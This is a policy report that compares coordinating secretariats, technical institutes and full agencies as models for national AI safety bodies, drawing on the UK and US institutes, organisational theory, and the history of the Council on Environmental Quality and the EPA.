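# National AI Safety Bodies: Coordinating Secretariats or Full Agencies

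## What national AI safety bodies do and the forms they take

A national AI safety body is a part of government whose job is to understand or reduce the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. The first were the AI safety institutes that the United Kingdom and the United States announced in 2023. Nine countries and the European Union now belong to an international network of such bodies. Some members test AI models with their own scientists, some rely mostly on tests that others develop, and the EU's AI Office enforces a law. A government setting up such a body can choose anything from a small office that coordinates existing ministries to an agency with its own legal duty, staff and powers.

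The choice between a coordinating secretariat and a full agency matters most when a company has built a new frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. One group in government may test the model, another may receive the results, and a third may have the power to act on them.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests AI models. In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that its scientists were evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The institute gets access to models before release under voluntary agreements with the developers, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute's founding paper, lists policymakers,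 regulators, companies, foreign partners and the public as recipients of its findings, where sharing is appropriate. Ministers wrote in the same paper that the institute "is not a regulator", that it would not certify any system as safe and that it would hold no responsibility for release decisions. A worrying finding therefore goes to the developer, who may or may not fix the problem, and to ministers, who would need some other legal authority to step in.

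More offices share the work in the United States. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that asked for a voluntary framework under which developers show the government their most capable models for up to 30 days before other partners get them. The Treasury, the Department of War (through the National Security Agency) and Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency) had to design it. They had to consult three more officials, including the commerce secretary, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*. The same agencies write a classified benchmark that determines which models the framework covers. Trump also ruled out using the order to make developers clear their models in advance, as Federal News Network reported in *AI executive order sets stage for new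 cybersecurity directives* (2026). The administration finalised the framework in August but had still not published it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders could not check which office receives a result or what it does next.

*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (Associated Press, 2026) contrasts AI safety with car safety. For cars, a single agency, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, runs crash tests with dummies, analyses and publishes the data, and sets national standards.

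### The functions

A body of this kind may have up to seven functions. Few have all of them.

- Testing. The body runs model evaluations, which are structured tests for dangerous abilities, failures or weak safeguards. The British institute's early tests covered help with cyber-attacks, expert knowledge of chemistry and biology, the ability to act autonomously, and how easily users could get round a model's safeguards.
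- Research. Nobody yet knows how to test these systems well, so the body also works on the methods, and on ways of making the systems themselves safer. One British line of work is the "safety case", a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting.
- Standards. The body writes guidance for developers and other testers. A recent example is NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft that the US standards agency put out for comment in November; "SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI, and "uplift" is what a system adds to what a person could do without it. Turning guidance into a binding rule takes legal authority.
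- Advice to ministers. Somebody has to turn a test result into something a minister can use. In Britain the founding paper paired the institute with a Central AI Risk Function in the science department for this purpose.
- Coordination of ministries. AI risks cross departmental lines. In October 2026 the British government announced that a ministry, the National Cyber Security Centre and the institute would work out together how to contain AI agents that cause incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.
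- International liaison. The body shares methods, and sometimes results, with its foreign counterparts. Results are the harder part. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, pointed out that companies may be less willing to let an institute test a model if the findings will travel, and that findings about cyber-attacks touch national security.
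- Enforcement. The body can demand information, order a change or penalise a company that breaks a rule.

These functions need very different resources. Coordination needs ministers' attention and a few capable officials. Testing needs scientists, computing power and access to the model, either by the developer's consent or by legal right. Enforcement needs a statute. Deciding on the functions first narrows the choice of form, but governments have often set up the body first and settled its functions later.

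### Three forms and five features

A coordinating secretariat is a small office that convenes ministries, prepares common positions and tracks commitments, while the ministries keep the powers and most of the experts. A technical institute is a government research and testing body that produces findings but cannot compel anyone to act on them. A full agency has its own legal duty, budget and expert staff, and usually powers to demand information or order action.

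Five features distinguish coordinating secretariats from full agencies. Legal basis is whether an act of the legislature establishes the body or sets its duties or powers, in which case a minister cannot abolish it alone. The primary mandate is the body's main duty, as opposed to one of several it must balance. Staff and budget covers the source of the money as well as the amount. Powers are what the body can make others do. Place in government means the host department, if there is one, and the number of management layers between the body and a minister or head of government. The table shows the pure types.

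| Feature | Coordinating secretariat | Technical institute | Full agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Usually a decision by the head of government or cabinet | Usually a decision by a minister | An act of the legislature |
| Primary mandate | Common positions across ministries | Reliable findings about AI systems | A legal duty to protect the public from a risk |
| Staff and budget | Small; experts stay in the ministries | Scientists, engineers and computing, paid for by the host | Its own experts and its own budget |
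| Powers | To convene and to track commitments | To publish and advise; it sees models by consent | Usually to demand information or order action |
| Place in government | Near the prime minister or president | Inside a department or a larger agency | Under its own head, inside a department or apart from one |

Hardly any real body fits one column. The British institute is well funded and well staffed, and it reports directly to its department. But it has no basis in legislation, and political decisions shifted its mandate twice in 15 months, from AI safety broadly towards national security, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on strains in AI governance. It also cannot compel a company to hand over a model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the institute therefore depends on goodwill, and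 that its access to new models lapsed for 17 days in the autumn of 2026 after the White House asked American developers to hold them back.

Its American counterpart is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It has a similar mandate but a much smaller budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British one, according to the Associated Press. CAISSI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which belongs to the Commerce Department. In October 2026 the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to a report in The Information that CNA carried as *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Critics fear that officials so close to the president will soften or bury findings, while others expect the centre to gain prominence and perhaps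 money. Both could be right, because distance from the president protects a body's findings but also makes them easier to ignore.

The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced in October 2026, is close to the secretariat end of the range. It reports directly to the president and his chief of staff, and the four officials who lead it, headed by the director of national intelligence, all run or help run another organization. Its task is to coordinate the federal government's effort to keep the United States ahead in AI, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, so safety is not its primary mandate. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, has a statute and real powers, but its remit is so broad that safety must compete with innovation and the spread of AI.

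The secretariat and the full agency are therefore best understood as two ends of a range, with technical institutes at various points between them. A government decides each of the five features separately, and can give a body a lot of one and little of another.

### How the first bodies arose

The British institute began as a temporary team. In April 2023 the government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with an initial £100 million. It became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and the AI Safety Institute in November, around the time of Britain's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The institute took over only one of the taskforce's three jobs, safety research and testing. The other two, finding uses for AI in public services and building up the country's AI capabilities, stayed in the department as policy work. The government also promised to continue the taskforce's 2024–25 funding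 each year for the rest of the decade, provided it was still needed. That is a firmer promise than most new offices get, though a later minister could withdraw it.

The United States announced its institute in the same month, and Japan followed in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) grouped these three as a "first wave". The survey, published in October 2024, is dated but still gives a clear account of what the founders had in mind. All three bodies were technical government institutions with a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. Their work covered research, standards and cooperation, with evaluations central to all three. By the time of the survey, however, only the British institute had published substantial evaluations. The American institute had detailed plans, about a dozen staff and $10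 million. Japan's had said it would do no research and development and would draw on tests from abroad.

Araujo and colleagues thought the lack of powers was mostly an advantage. Small, expert bodies without the power to license or fine could avoid heavy procedure and political fights, and they judged that in most countries an institute would do better to keep clear of regulation. They also suggested that being part of government helped the institutes negotiate access to models, because companies that refused might face stronger enforcement later. These two arguments are in tension. If companies cooperate partly because they fear a law, an institute without powers depends on powers that somebody else might one day use, and it loses leverage if the law never looks likely. The survey cannot settle the point because no first-wave institute had powers. Araujo and colleagues also recorded critics'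 complaints that the institutes were too narrowly focused, overlapped with existing standards bodies and were too close to the companies they tested.

On 21 May 2024, at a second summit, leaders of ten countries and the EU declared a shared ambition to build an international network of AI safety institutes. The UK government published their declaration as the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) first met in San Francisco on 21 November. It had ten members, including Kenya, which had joined since the summit, and the EU, through which alone Germany and Italy took part. The members described themselves as technical organisations and agreed to work on research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development.

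The network had no procedure for admitting members or making decisions, and Adan and colleagues thought it was better to call it a gathering than an organisation. They proposed a small secretariat, with permanent seats for the most developed institutes (probably the British and American ones) and a few rotating seats for others. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* reports that in December 2025 the members made Britain the coordinator and renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" from the title. The British institute had already replaced "safety" with "security" in its own name. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network met in Seoul in 2026 and completed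 its first guidance on good testing practice, including how to choose benchmarks and make results comparable.

### What can count as evidence

The evidence on which form works best comes from a few bodies, none more than about three years old. No controlled experiment has compared the forms, and any disasters these bodies prevented would be hard to count. Governments also chose the forms for reasons that affect the results. Britain's institute moved fast partly because the prime minister at the time backed it, and the EU's AI Office was given a law to administer. The cases are not independent either, since the British process shaped all three first-wave institutes.

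*The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 comparison by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, draws on staff interviews and compares the bodies' budgets, hosts and roles. It concludes that it was too early to say firmly which model works. The few figures available were about speed. The American institute had hired a head of AI safety 74 days into its setup, while the EU's AI Office still had nobody in the equivalent post after more than 104 days. These figures are fair evidence of how fast different bodies can hire, but they don't measure whether anyone is safer as a result.

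Without an experiment, researchers have to rely on other kinds of evidence, each with a weakness. Theories of government organisation predict how a body's mandate and host will shape its behaviour, but scholars developed them in other policy fields. American environmental policy since 1970 has involved both a coordinating council and a full agency within one government. This is about as close to a fair comparison as history provides, but it covers a single country and a different problem. Studies of environment and climate ministries cover many countries, but governments that create a ministry may already have cared more about the subject. Case histories from security, nuclear safety and equality policy can show how a body gained or lost influence, but the choice of cases may bias the conclusions. Research on how scientific findings reach decision-makers is relevant to every form, since even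 a full agency can fail to act on what its own scientists know. Only the record of the AI bodies themselves is directly about the subject, and there is very little of it so far.

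## What theories of government organisation predict

Most theory about how to organise a government comes from American lawyers, economists and political scientists who studied forests, dams, food and finance. It usually starts with delegation. A legislature or minister (the "principal") lacks the time or knowledge to do a job, so it hands the job to a public body (the "agent"), whose staff soon know more about the work than the principal does. The principal then has to steer people it cannot fully observe. The arguments for a coordinating secretariat and for a full agency both start from this problem, and each includes a step that may be wrong.

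### The secretariat as a hub

The argument for a secretariat is that AI risks concern many ministries, which already have legal powers and experts but lack a shared understanding of the risks and a shared plan. On this view, a small office can supply both without taking powers or experts from any ministry, and a head of government can create it without waiting for a statute.

The claim about speed is sound. The *AI Governance Authority Options Memo* (2023), from the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, compares three options for a new AI body: a standalone agency, an office in an existing department, and a unit in the president's office. The standalone agency costs the most to set up because it cannot borrow a host organisation's personnel, computing and legal services.

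A secretariat also provokes less resistance because it takes no powers from existing agencies. Freeman and Rossi (2012) point out in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* that once several agencies share a field, congressional committees, officials and interest groups grow attached to the arrangement and defend it. In the financial reforms of 2010, Congress kept the regulators of securities and commodity futures separate, despite proposals to merge them.

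A central hub can reduce the number of communication channels ministries need. If eight ministries have a stake in AI and each must keep the others informed, they need 8 × 7 ÷ 2 = 28 channels, counting each pair once. If they all report to a hub instead, they need eight. For *n* ministries, the comparison is *n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2 channels without a hub and *n* with one. With three ministries the two numbers are equal, so a hub saves nothing. A ninth ministry adds eight channels without a hub and only one with it. In American food safety, for example, Freeman and Rossi cite a newspaper's count of more than 15 federal agencies with 71 agreements between them, and 15 agencies make 105 pairs.

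But the calculation counts only channels, and any of the 28 pairs of ministries can still disagree after the hub opens. Suppose a common position needs everyone's consent and each of the eight ministries is 90% likely to accept a proposal, independently of the others. The chance that all eight accept is 0.9 to the power of eight, or about 43%. If a good secretariat finds a better proposal that each ministry is 95% likely to accept, the chance of agreement rises to about 66%. In the remaining third of cases, someone other than the secretariat normally has to decide.

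Voluntary coordination works when the parties expect to gain from it. In 2009 President Obama announced that the Environmental Protection Agency and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration would write joint rules for new cars. The first regulated greenhouse gases in grams per mile, the second regulated fuel economy in miles per gallon, and they used different technical models and penalties. Their staff met regularly, often daily, and produced a single compliance system. Freeman had worked in the White House on several of the initiatives the article describes, so this is partly an insider's account. Even so, she and Rossi conclude that where conflict is high, joint work needs "a designated ultimate arbiter".

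A secretariat cannot overrule a ministry or move money from a ministry that ignores the plan to one that carries it out. Its influence comes from access to the leader. According to Freeman and Rossi, White House advisers without statutory authority can still bring agencies into line because officials value the meetings and invitations these advisers control and believe they are close to the president. This influence presumably lasts only as long as the leader's interest. A legislature can give a coordinator stronger powers. In 2004 Congress created a director of national intelligence with some control over the intelligence agencies' budgets and personnel, although the director still had to coordinate with the Defense Department's own intelligence units.

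Charlotte Stix's *Foundations for the future* (2021) applied similar reasoning to AI before any AI safety institute existed. It sorted possible institutions into four roles: a coordinator, an analyser that maps gaps and trends, a developer that drafts policies, and an investigator that checks whether companies or governments obey the rules. Stix thought a coordinator would provide useful neutral ground and shared administrative support. She worried that members with the most resources would dominate the common position, and that a coordinator would become less useful as it took on more members and topics. She was thinking mainly of groups of countries, but the point also applies to ministries. If the economics ministry has the most AI staff, its view will probably shape the common position.

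### Primary and secondary duties

One argument for a full agency is that officials tend to neglect duties outside their agency's main task. In *Bureaucracy* (1989), the American political scientist James Q. Wilson noted that every agency has such secondary duties, which he called "contextual goals", and that a typical agency "will resist taking on new tasks that seem incompatible with its dominant culture".

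In *Too Many Things to Do*, the law professor Eric Biber (2009) uses the economics of incentives to explain why officials neglect some of their duties. Principals reward what they can measure. Some duties help each other, while others compete for the same time, land or money. Officials will therefore do too much of the duties that are easy to measure and too little of those that are hard to measure and conflict with them. Biber stresses that this happens even when staff share the principal's aims and no industry has undue influence over them.

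Suppose an hour spent helping AI companies grow is worth 1 unit to the public, and overseers always notice the benefit. An hour spent on safety is worth 3 units, but overseers notice the benefit only one time in ten. The expected credit is 1 for growth and 0.3 for safety, so an official who wants credit will choose growth, even though safety is worth three times as much.

AI safety fits the description of a neglected duty fairly well. Its successes are accidents that did not happen, which are hard to count, and a careful test may delay a product that an economics ministry wants released. This is the best theoretical argument for giving safety its own agency, where it would be the primary mandate.

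Biber's main evidence is the history of the US Forest Service. A 1960 statute told the service to manage the national forests for recreation, grazing, timber, water and wildlife together, but for years afterwards it still favoured timber. Harvests were easy to count, and managers judged staff by timber quotas. More than 90% of the service's professional employees in the 1950s were foresters, whose training also favoured timber. Biber acknowledges a rival explanation, that members of Congress pressed the service to cut more and part of its budget depended on timber sales. To that extent, the service was doing what some of its principals wanted. The case shows a secondary duty losing out, but it doesn't cleanly separate the effects of quotas and training from those of political and budget pressure.

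Statistical studies of another American regulator suggest that a legislature can change how an existing body treats competing duties by rewriting the law, a cheaper remedy than a new agency and a more reliable one than a change of government. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission licenses hydropower dams and has to weigh electricity against fish and wildlife. *Testing theories of agency behavior* (2001) covers 933 recommendations that wildlife agencies made on 72 dams relicensed between 1980 and 1996. It found that a new statute substantially altered the commission's decisions, while the arrival of the Clinton administration had a mixed effect. *Balancing Environmental Protection and Energy Production in the Federal Hydropower Licensing Process*, a study of nearly 500 licences issued from 1983 to 2005, also found that legislative and institutional constraints were by far the largest influence.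 Both studies cover only one commission and one type of decision.

Another remedy is to let one agency press another. In *Public Agencies as Lobbyists*, DeShazo and Freeman (2005) argued that Congress can empower agencies to lobby each other and so force attention to secondary mandates. Freeman and Rossi arrange the available tools by strength:

- The deciding agency may consult another agency.
- It must consult, but can decide as it likes.
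- It must answer the other agency's comments in public.
- The other agency's view stands unless the deciding agency can justify departing from it.
- Both must agree, so that either can block the decision.

The options in the middle of this list matter for AI because they give a technical institute more influence without making it a regulator of companies. A law could, for instance, require a minister to reply publicly to every serious finding. The stronger tools cost more. Biber's example is the Endangered Species Act, which requires federal agencies to consult wildlife officials before they act. Agencies that disregard the advice risk losing in court, so the advice carries weight, but the litigation can be expensive enough to cancel out the benefit.

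Creating a separate agency also has drawbacks. Congress has split agencies to separate conflicting duties, as when it divided the immigration service into one body that handles applications and two that police the border and enforce immigration law. Biber thinks this works only when the duties can be separated. Separate agencies for logging, mining and grazing on the same land would need another body to coordinate them, and that body would face all the original conflicts.

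In *Beyond Agency Core Mission* (2016), Yoon-Ho Alex Lee, also a law professor, makes the broader objection. He accepts that a narrow mission makes an agency easier to run, because its staff can specialise and have fewer aims to balance, but argues that it also leads to duplicated work, negotiations between agencies and problems that belong to no agency's mission. In an example close to AI, critics urged the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, not to set cybersecurity standards. The commission had the legal authority to do so, but the critics argued that cybersecurity was not its mission. An AI agency could similarly lead bank supervisors and health regulators to conclude that AI was no longer their responsibility.

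A primary mandate does not solve the problem of measurement either. Officials in an AI safety agency can count the models they test and the reports they publish, but they cannot easily count the dangers their tests miss. Biber's theory implies that they will drift towards running more tests, including easy ones that tell them little.

### Insulation, expertise and capture

Supporters of an agency also want to insulate it from politics. An unwelcome finding is harder to suppress if a statute sets the agency's duties, it has its own budget and a minister cannot easily dismiss its head. Freeman and Rossi noted in 2012 that American presidents had less control over independent agencies because the law limited their powers to appoint and remove the leaders. Such limits last only while courts and legislatures uphold them. Legal independence can protect a body that has political support, but it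 doesn't create that support. Stix made a related argument for a policy-drafting body whose mandate would outlast elections. She also noted that several governments had tried to add a commissioner for future generations, but most of these efforts failed after a short time.

The other attraction of a standalone agency is expertise. The Special Competitive Studies Project describes such an agency as a "locus of expertise and institutional memory". That expertise is hard to build, and the memo sets out four ways of staffing an AI body, each with drawbacks. Permanent employees reduce conflicts of interest, but they need competitive pay and can lose touch with a fast-moving industry. Fellows on loan from companies and universities bring current knowledge, but some will later return to competitors of companies whose secrets they have seen. Part-time outside reviewers are cheaper but may not have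 enough hours for complicated cases. A federally funded research centre, which works closely with government without being part of it, keeps its knowledge for longer, but it may not be cheaper and may also struggle to hire. Insulating an agency therefore does not guarantee expertise, and the fastest way to gain it is to bring in people with ties to the companies the agency oversees.

This leads to capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, warned that a single central body gives lobbyists a single target. They also saw a danger in having many bodies share a field, because powerful companies can send people to all of them and small organisations cannot. Research on lobbying supports the view that companies lobby the bodies that hold power. Lowry and Volkova (2024), in *Corporate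 Lobbying of Bureaucrats*, found that firms aim their lobbying at the agencies that can benefit them most, and that the results are stronger where staff often move between the agency and the private sector. When a 2024 court decision weakened American agencies, the shares of firms that had lobbied them did worse than those of other firms.

Capture theory suggests that an AI secretariat would attract few lobbyists because it has little to give them. The lobbyists would instead go to the ministries that hold the powers. The risk of capture doesn't clearly favour a secretariat or a full agency, but it is a reason to restrict the movement of staff between any regulator and its industry.

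Turf wars are a more serious objection to a new agency. Before the Department of Homeland Security opened, more than 40 federal agencies worked in its field, and Congress could combine so many of them only because of the emergency after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Freeman and Rossi consider it highly debatable whether the merger improved efficiency or effectiveness. Disputes over drug investigations continued after it, and government auditors concluded that these could duplicate work and endanger officers. A merger can turn a dispute between agencies into one between divisions of a single agency, but that may still be progress because the divisions have a common boss who can end it.

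Cihon and colleagues add that central institutions are slow to set up and hard to change, and that their failures are likely to be larger in scale. They concluded that locking in an inadequate structure could be worse than having no central structure. Their evidence comes from international bodies, and only part of it applies to national ones. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and eight more to enter into force because many governments had to consent, whereas one parliament can pass a law in months. The warning about lock-in does apply, because a weak national agency could become an excuse for not building a better one.

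### Whether AI is one field

Some critics think that any AI agency would be a mistake. Around 2020 Mark Robbins, in the Canadian magazine *Policy Options*, argued against a department of AI for Canada. He wrote that a camera system that identifies suspects has little in common technically with a translation service, and that existing rules already govern most uses of AI. He compared AI with electricity, which is found everywhere, and argued that no sensible government would put every use of it under a "department of electricity".

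Robbins also expected a central department to gather up the government's AI specialists, leaving the other ministries with few or none. Canada had tried something similar in 2011, when it moved government computing into one organisation, Shared Services Canada. Critics later blamed the change for worse services, and the government judged that the organisation needed "renewal" nine years after its founding.

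Cihon and colleagues had already argued that energy and the environment are, like AI, hard to define, yet many countries have ministries for both. They suggested focusing on a manageable part of AI, such as its most dangerous applications or the large computing facilities behind it.

That answer has become stronger with time. One general-purpose model can now translate, write software and interpret camera images, so the applications that Robbins treated as unrelated increasingly depend on the same few products. An agency could cover frontier models and leave traffic cameras to traffic regulators. His warning about draining ministries of expertise still applies, because they would still need staff who understand how AI behaves in a hospital or a bank. Somebody would also now have to decide which models count as frontier models, and revise that decision as ordinary models catch up. The American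 framework for early access uses a classified benchmark for this.

The Special Competitive Studies Project took a middle position. It thought existing regulators should identify the high-consequence uses of AI in their own sectors, with a central body either regulating directly or helping them to do so consistently. It saw a risk that if a central office reviewed a system first, the sector regulator would rubber-stamp the result.

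### A dangerous finding two weeks before release

Suppose a company plans to release a new frontier model in 14 days, and testing finds that the model can break into widely used bank software. Finance officials want time for the banks to repair the software. Economics officials worry that a delay will drive the company abroad. The intelligence services may prefer to keep the flaw secret. How the government settles this disagreement depends on whether its AI body is a coordinating secretariat or a full agency.

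If a country has only a secretariat, which has no testers, the finding comes from the company's own testers, and the company may choose whom to tell. The secretariat is most useful if the company tells one ministry, because it can then inform the other seven the same afternoon and call a meeting. When finance and economics officials disagree, the secretariat can only write down both positions and send them to the prime minister. The bank supervisor can order banks to protect their systems, but nobody can order the company to wait unless an older law applies. So the company decides, perhaps after a call from the prime minister. Such requests sometimes work, as the White House's request to American developers did in the autumn of 2026.

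A technical institute lets government scientists make the discovery themselves, if the company has agreed to pre-deployment access, which is permission for an outside body to test a model before its release. The scientists can establish how often the attack succeeds, which software is vulnerable and whether the company's safeguards prevent it. The company and the minister hear about it at once, with much better evidence, but the company still decides what to do. The institute could publish a warning, but a detailed one would help thieves, and the institute might lose access to the next model if it quarrelled with the company in public. If the institute's host department exists mainly to promote growth, Biber's theory also predicts some pressure on officials to word their advice to the minister less strongly.

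Under a full agency, the law obliges the company to open the model to the agency's testers or to report the danger itself. The head of the agency can then order a delay, stronger safeguards or an early release to banks alone, and can penalise the company if it refuses. Of the three forms, only a full agency gives the decision to an official whose main duty is safety.

Even here the two weeks may not be enough. The order needs a legal trigger, and a statute written some years earlier may not cover this ability. The company can challenge the order in court. The agency does not know how long banks need to repair their software, so it still has to coordinate with the bank supervisor to find out. Its primary mandate can also skew its judgement. The same model could help banks find their own weaknesses, but an agency that answers for accidents has little reason to weigh that benefit fully. One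 of Freeman and Rossi's tools would help with both problems. The law could require the agency to accept the bank supervisor's estimate unless it gives reasons for departing from it.

The case also suggests that the important powers need not belong to one body. A technical institute with a legal right to test and a minister with an emergency power to postpone a release would together do most of what the agency does here. Whether the people who estimate a danger should also decide how to respond is a separate and much older debate.

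### What theory cannot settle

These theories predict the direction of an effect but almost never its size. In Lee's framework, for example, a narrow agency saves effort internally but creates work outside it, so the right choice depends on which amount is larger, and nobody has measured either for AI. Similarly, theory predicts that one body is easier and cheaper to capture than several, but not how much more companies with very large budgets would have to spend to capture several, or whether they would notice the cost.

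Theory also tends to assume that the principal, here the ministers, wants the job done. If ministers do not want to hear that a profitable model is dangerous, a secretariat will probably never raise the danger and an institute's report may go unread. An agency would be better protected because its duty would remain in law, but ministers could still underfund it or appoint a compliant head. No organisational form can make up for a lack of political will, though the form may determine how long a body survives without it.

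Theory also leaves open which body should come first. A government could begin with a secretariat because it is quick to set up, and add powers once it understands the problem. Stix's argument about lock-in counts against this, because ministries and companies that get used to a weak body will defend it. The argument counts equally against founding a powerful agency before anyone knows which powers it needs. Only history can show whether weak bodies tend to grow stronger or stay as they are, and whether a government that has both a coordinator and an agency benefits more from one than the other.

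## A coordinating council and a full agency side by side: United States environmental policy since 1970

The United States created both a coordinating council and a full agency for the environment in 1970. The Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) began on 1 January as a small office serving the president. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) opened in December with thousands of staff and the power to enforce pollution standards. Both still exist, so the same presidents, Congresses and courts have acted on both for more than half a century.

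President Nixon had first tried a weaker body, an Environmental Quality Council within his cabinet, which he set up four months after his inauguration in 1969. Opponents dismissed it as ceremonial, according to EPA's *The Guardian*, a history of the agency's origins. Nixon had already asked Roy Ash, the founder of Litton Industries, to review the organisation of the executive branch, and that November the review expanded to include the environment. Meanwhile, Congress wrote its own environmental law.

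### The council and the impact statement

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which Nixon signed on 1 January 1970, placed the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) in the Executive Office of the President, the group of staff offices around the president. The act gave it three members, whom the president appoints with the Senate's consent. According to GAO's *The Council On Environmental Quality* (1981), a review by Congress's auditor, the council began with 18 people, peaked at 72 between 1971 and 1973, and had 49 in 1980, 17 of them temporary. Its yearly budget rose from $1.5 million to $3.1 million over the decade. It advised the president and Congress, coordinated other agencies' environmental work and published information.

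Although the council could not order a department to protect a river, it had influence through a duty that the same act placed on every federal agency. Before an agency takes a "major Federal action" that would significantly affect the environment, it must write an environmental impact statement, which describes the likely effects in detail.

Under NEPA, an agency that wants to build a dam first decides whether the environmental effects could be significant, and may write a shorter assessment if it is unsure. If they could be, it studies them along with the feasible alternatives, such as a smaller dam or none, and publishes the results in an environmental impact statement. The EPA must comment publicly on other agencies' statements, and must refer a proposal to the council if it finds the effects unsatisfactory, as National Law Review's *EPA Issues Updated NEPA Procedures and New Guidance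 on Section 309 Reviews* (2026) explains. The agency proposing the dam then makes the decision, and it may still build the dam because NEPA requires it to follow the procedure but doesn't dictate the result.

Congress chose this device because it expected agencies to resist. According to *The National Environmental Policy Act* (1976), a retrospective article, the drafters included "action-forcing" provisions because they knew that agencies would not change their policies willingly. In Biber's terms, the act attached a visible task to a duty that officials would otherwise neglect. The device also suited a small office. Agencies did the studies themselves, and citizens could sue an agency that skipped or botched one, so the council had little enforcement to do.

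It is harder to say how much the statements changed decisions. Congress wanted environmental concerns to be considered at the earliest and highest levels, aiming at "the jugular of federal policymaking", in the words of *The National Environmental Policy Act and Agency Policymaking*. The article's subtitle describes the law more modestly, as "neither paper tiger nor straitjacket".

At first the council could only advise agencies on how to write the statements, through guidelines that President Nixon ordered it to issue in March 1970. By 1973 it looked fragile. Liroff's *The Council on Environmental Quality* (1973) described massive staff turnover and a hostile review by the president's budget office. In 1977 President Carter's budget office advised him to abolish the council or greatly reduce its importance, but *Reorganization* (1977) reported that he kept it. That year he also signed Executive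 Order 11991, which required the council to issue regulations and agencies to follow them. The council issued them in 1978, and they stayed almost unchanged until 2020.

GAO also found that the council had much more influence than its legal powers implied. Its chairman attended Cabinet meetings, and agencies cooperated because they believed the council spoke for the president. It helped prepare the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, and its work on endangered species led to an executive order in 1977. GAO concluded that the council had succeeded and that no other agency could fill the role as well. That conclusion rests mostly on interviews with officials, the council's own staff and people who had asked for its reports, so it is good evidence of the council's reputation but weak evidence of any effect on the environment. GAO also found a sign that the council depended on other agencies,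 which paid $3.8 million of the $4.4 million cost of the seven contracts GAO examined.

### The case for a separate agency

In 1970 the federal government's pollution programmes were spread across several departments. The EPA Alumni Association's *Behind the Scenes at the Creation of EPA* is an interview with Chuck Elkins, who as a young budget examiner oversaw most of these programmes and then worked with Ash's group on merging them.

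The Ash Council (1970) sent Nixon its recommendation on 29 April. Its first reason was that pollution moves between air, water and land. A factory that cleans its smoke may produce solid waste that pollutes land or water, so separate programmes for air and water can shift the problem to each other. Its second reason was that every existing department had a main task that would bias its judgement. The health department might put health first when a standard affected roads or housing, and the Interior Department might favour natural resources over the interests of farmers or city dwellers. The department that set the standards would constantly make decisions for other departments, which would doubt its fairness.

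The group rejected three alternatives. It objected to a department of natural resources and environment, and to a bureau inside the health department, because of bias. The third alternative was a small standard-setting office in the president's staff, similar to a coordinating secretariat. The group conceded that leaving the pollution programmes where they were would have caused the least disruption, but said the office would have been "yet another coordinating entity of sorts", without the staff or money to make its standards matter. It reasoned that a standard-setter needs research to know that a standard is sound, monitoring to know whether it works, and enforcement against those who break it. The memo based this reasoning on principles of management and offered no data on how similar bodies had performed.

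The group also wanted the new agency to absorb CEQ, to avoid duplication, but Nixon kept them separate. In his message to Congress, reproduced in the White House's *Reorganization Plan No. 3 of 1970* (1970), he compared CEQ with the Council of Economic Advisers, as a top-level group concerned with broad policy, and described the EPA as an operating organisation that would set and enforce pollution standards. He admitted that the agency was an exception to his rule against creating new independent ones. Political pressure also favoured an independent agency. Senator Edmund Muskie was proposing one for pollution, and some officials feared that Nixon would look bad by comparison if he put the work in a department full of conflicting interests.

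Reorganization Plan No. 3 went to Congress on 9 July 1970. Under the law at the time, such a plan took effect unless either house rejected it. The table shows the main units the plan moved, with the Ash Council's staff figures.

| Work that moved to the EPA | Previous home | Staff in 1970 |
|---|---|---|
| Water pollution control | Interior | 2,290 |
| Air pollution control | Health, Education, and Welfare | 1,020 |
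| Solid waste, drinking water and some radiation work | Health, Education, and Welfare | Part of a unit of 1,865 |
| Pesticide registration | Agriculture | 286 |
| Limits on pesticides in food, and related research | Food and Drug Administration | 82 |
| Radiation standards for the general environment | Atomic Energy Commission | 20 |

Unlike the small council, the EPA had no founding statute. Its powers came from the pollution laws transferred to it along with its staff, and from stronger ones that Congress passed soon afterwards. The EPA is called independent because it is outside any department. The president chooses its administrator with the Senate's consent and can dismiss them at will.

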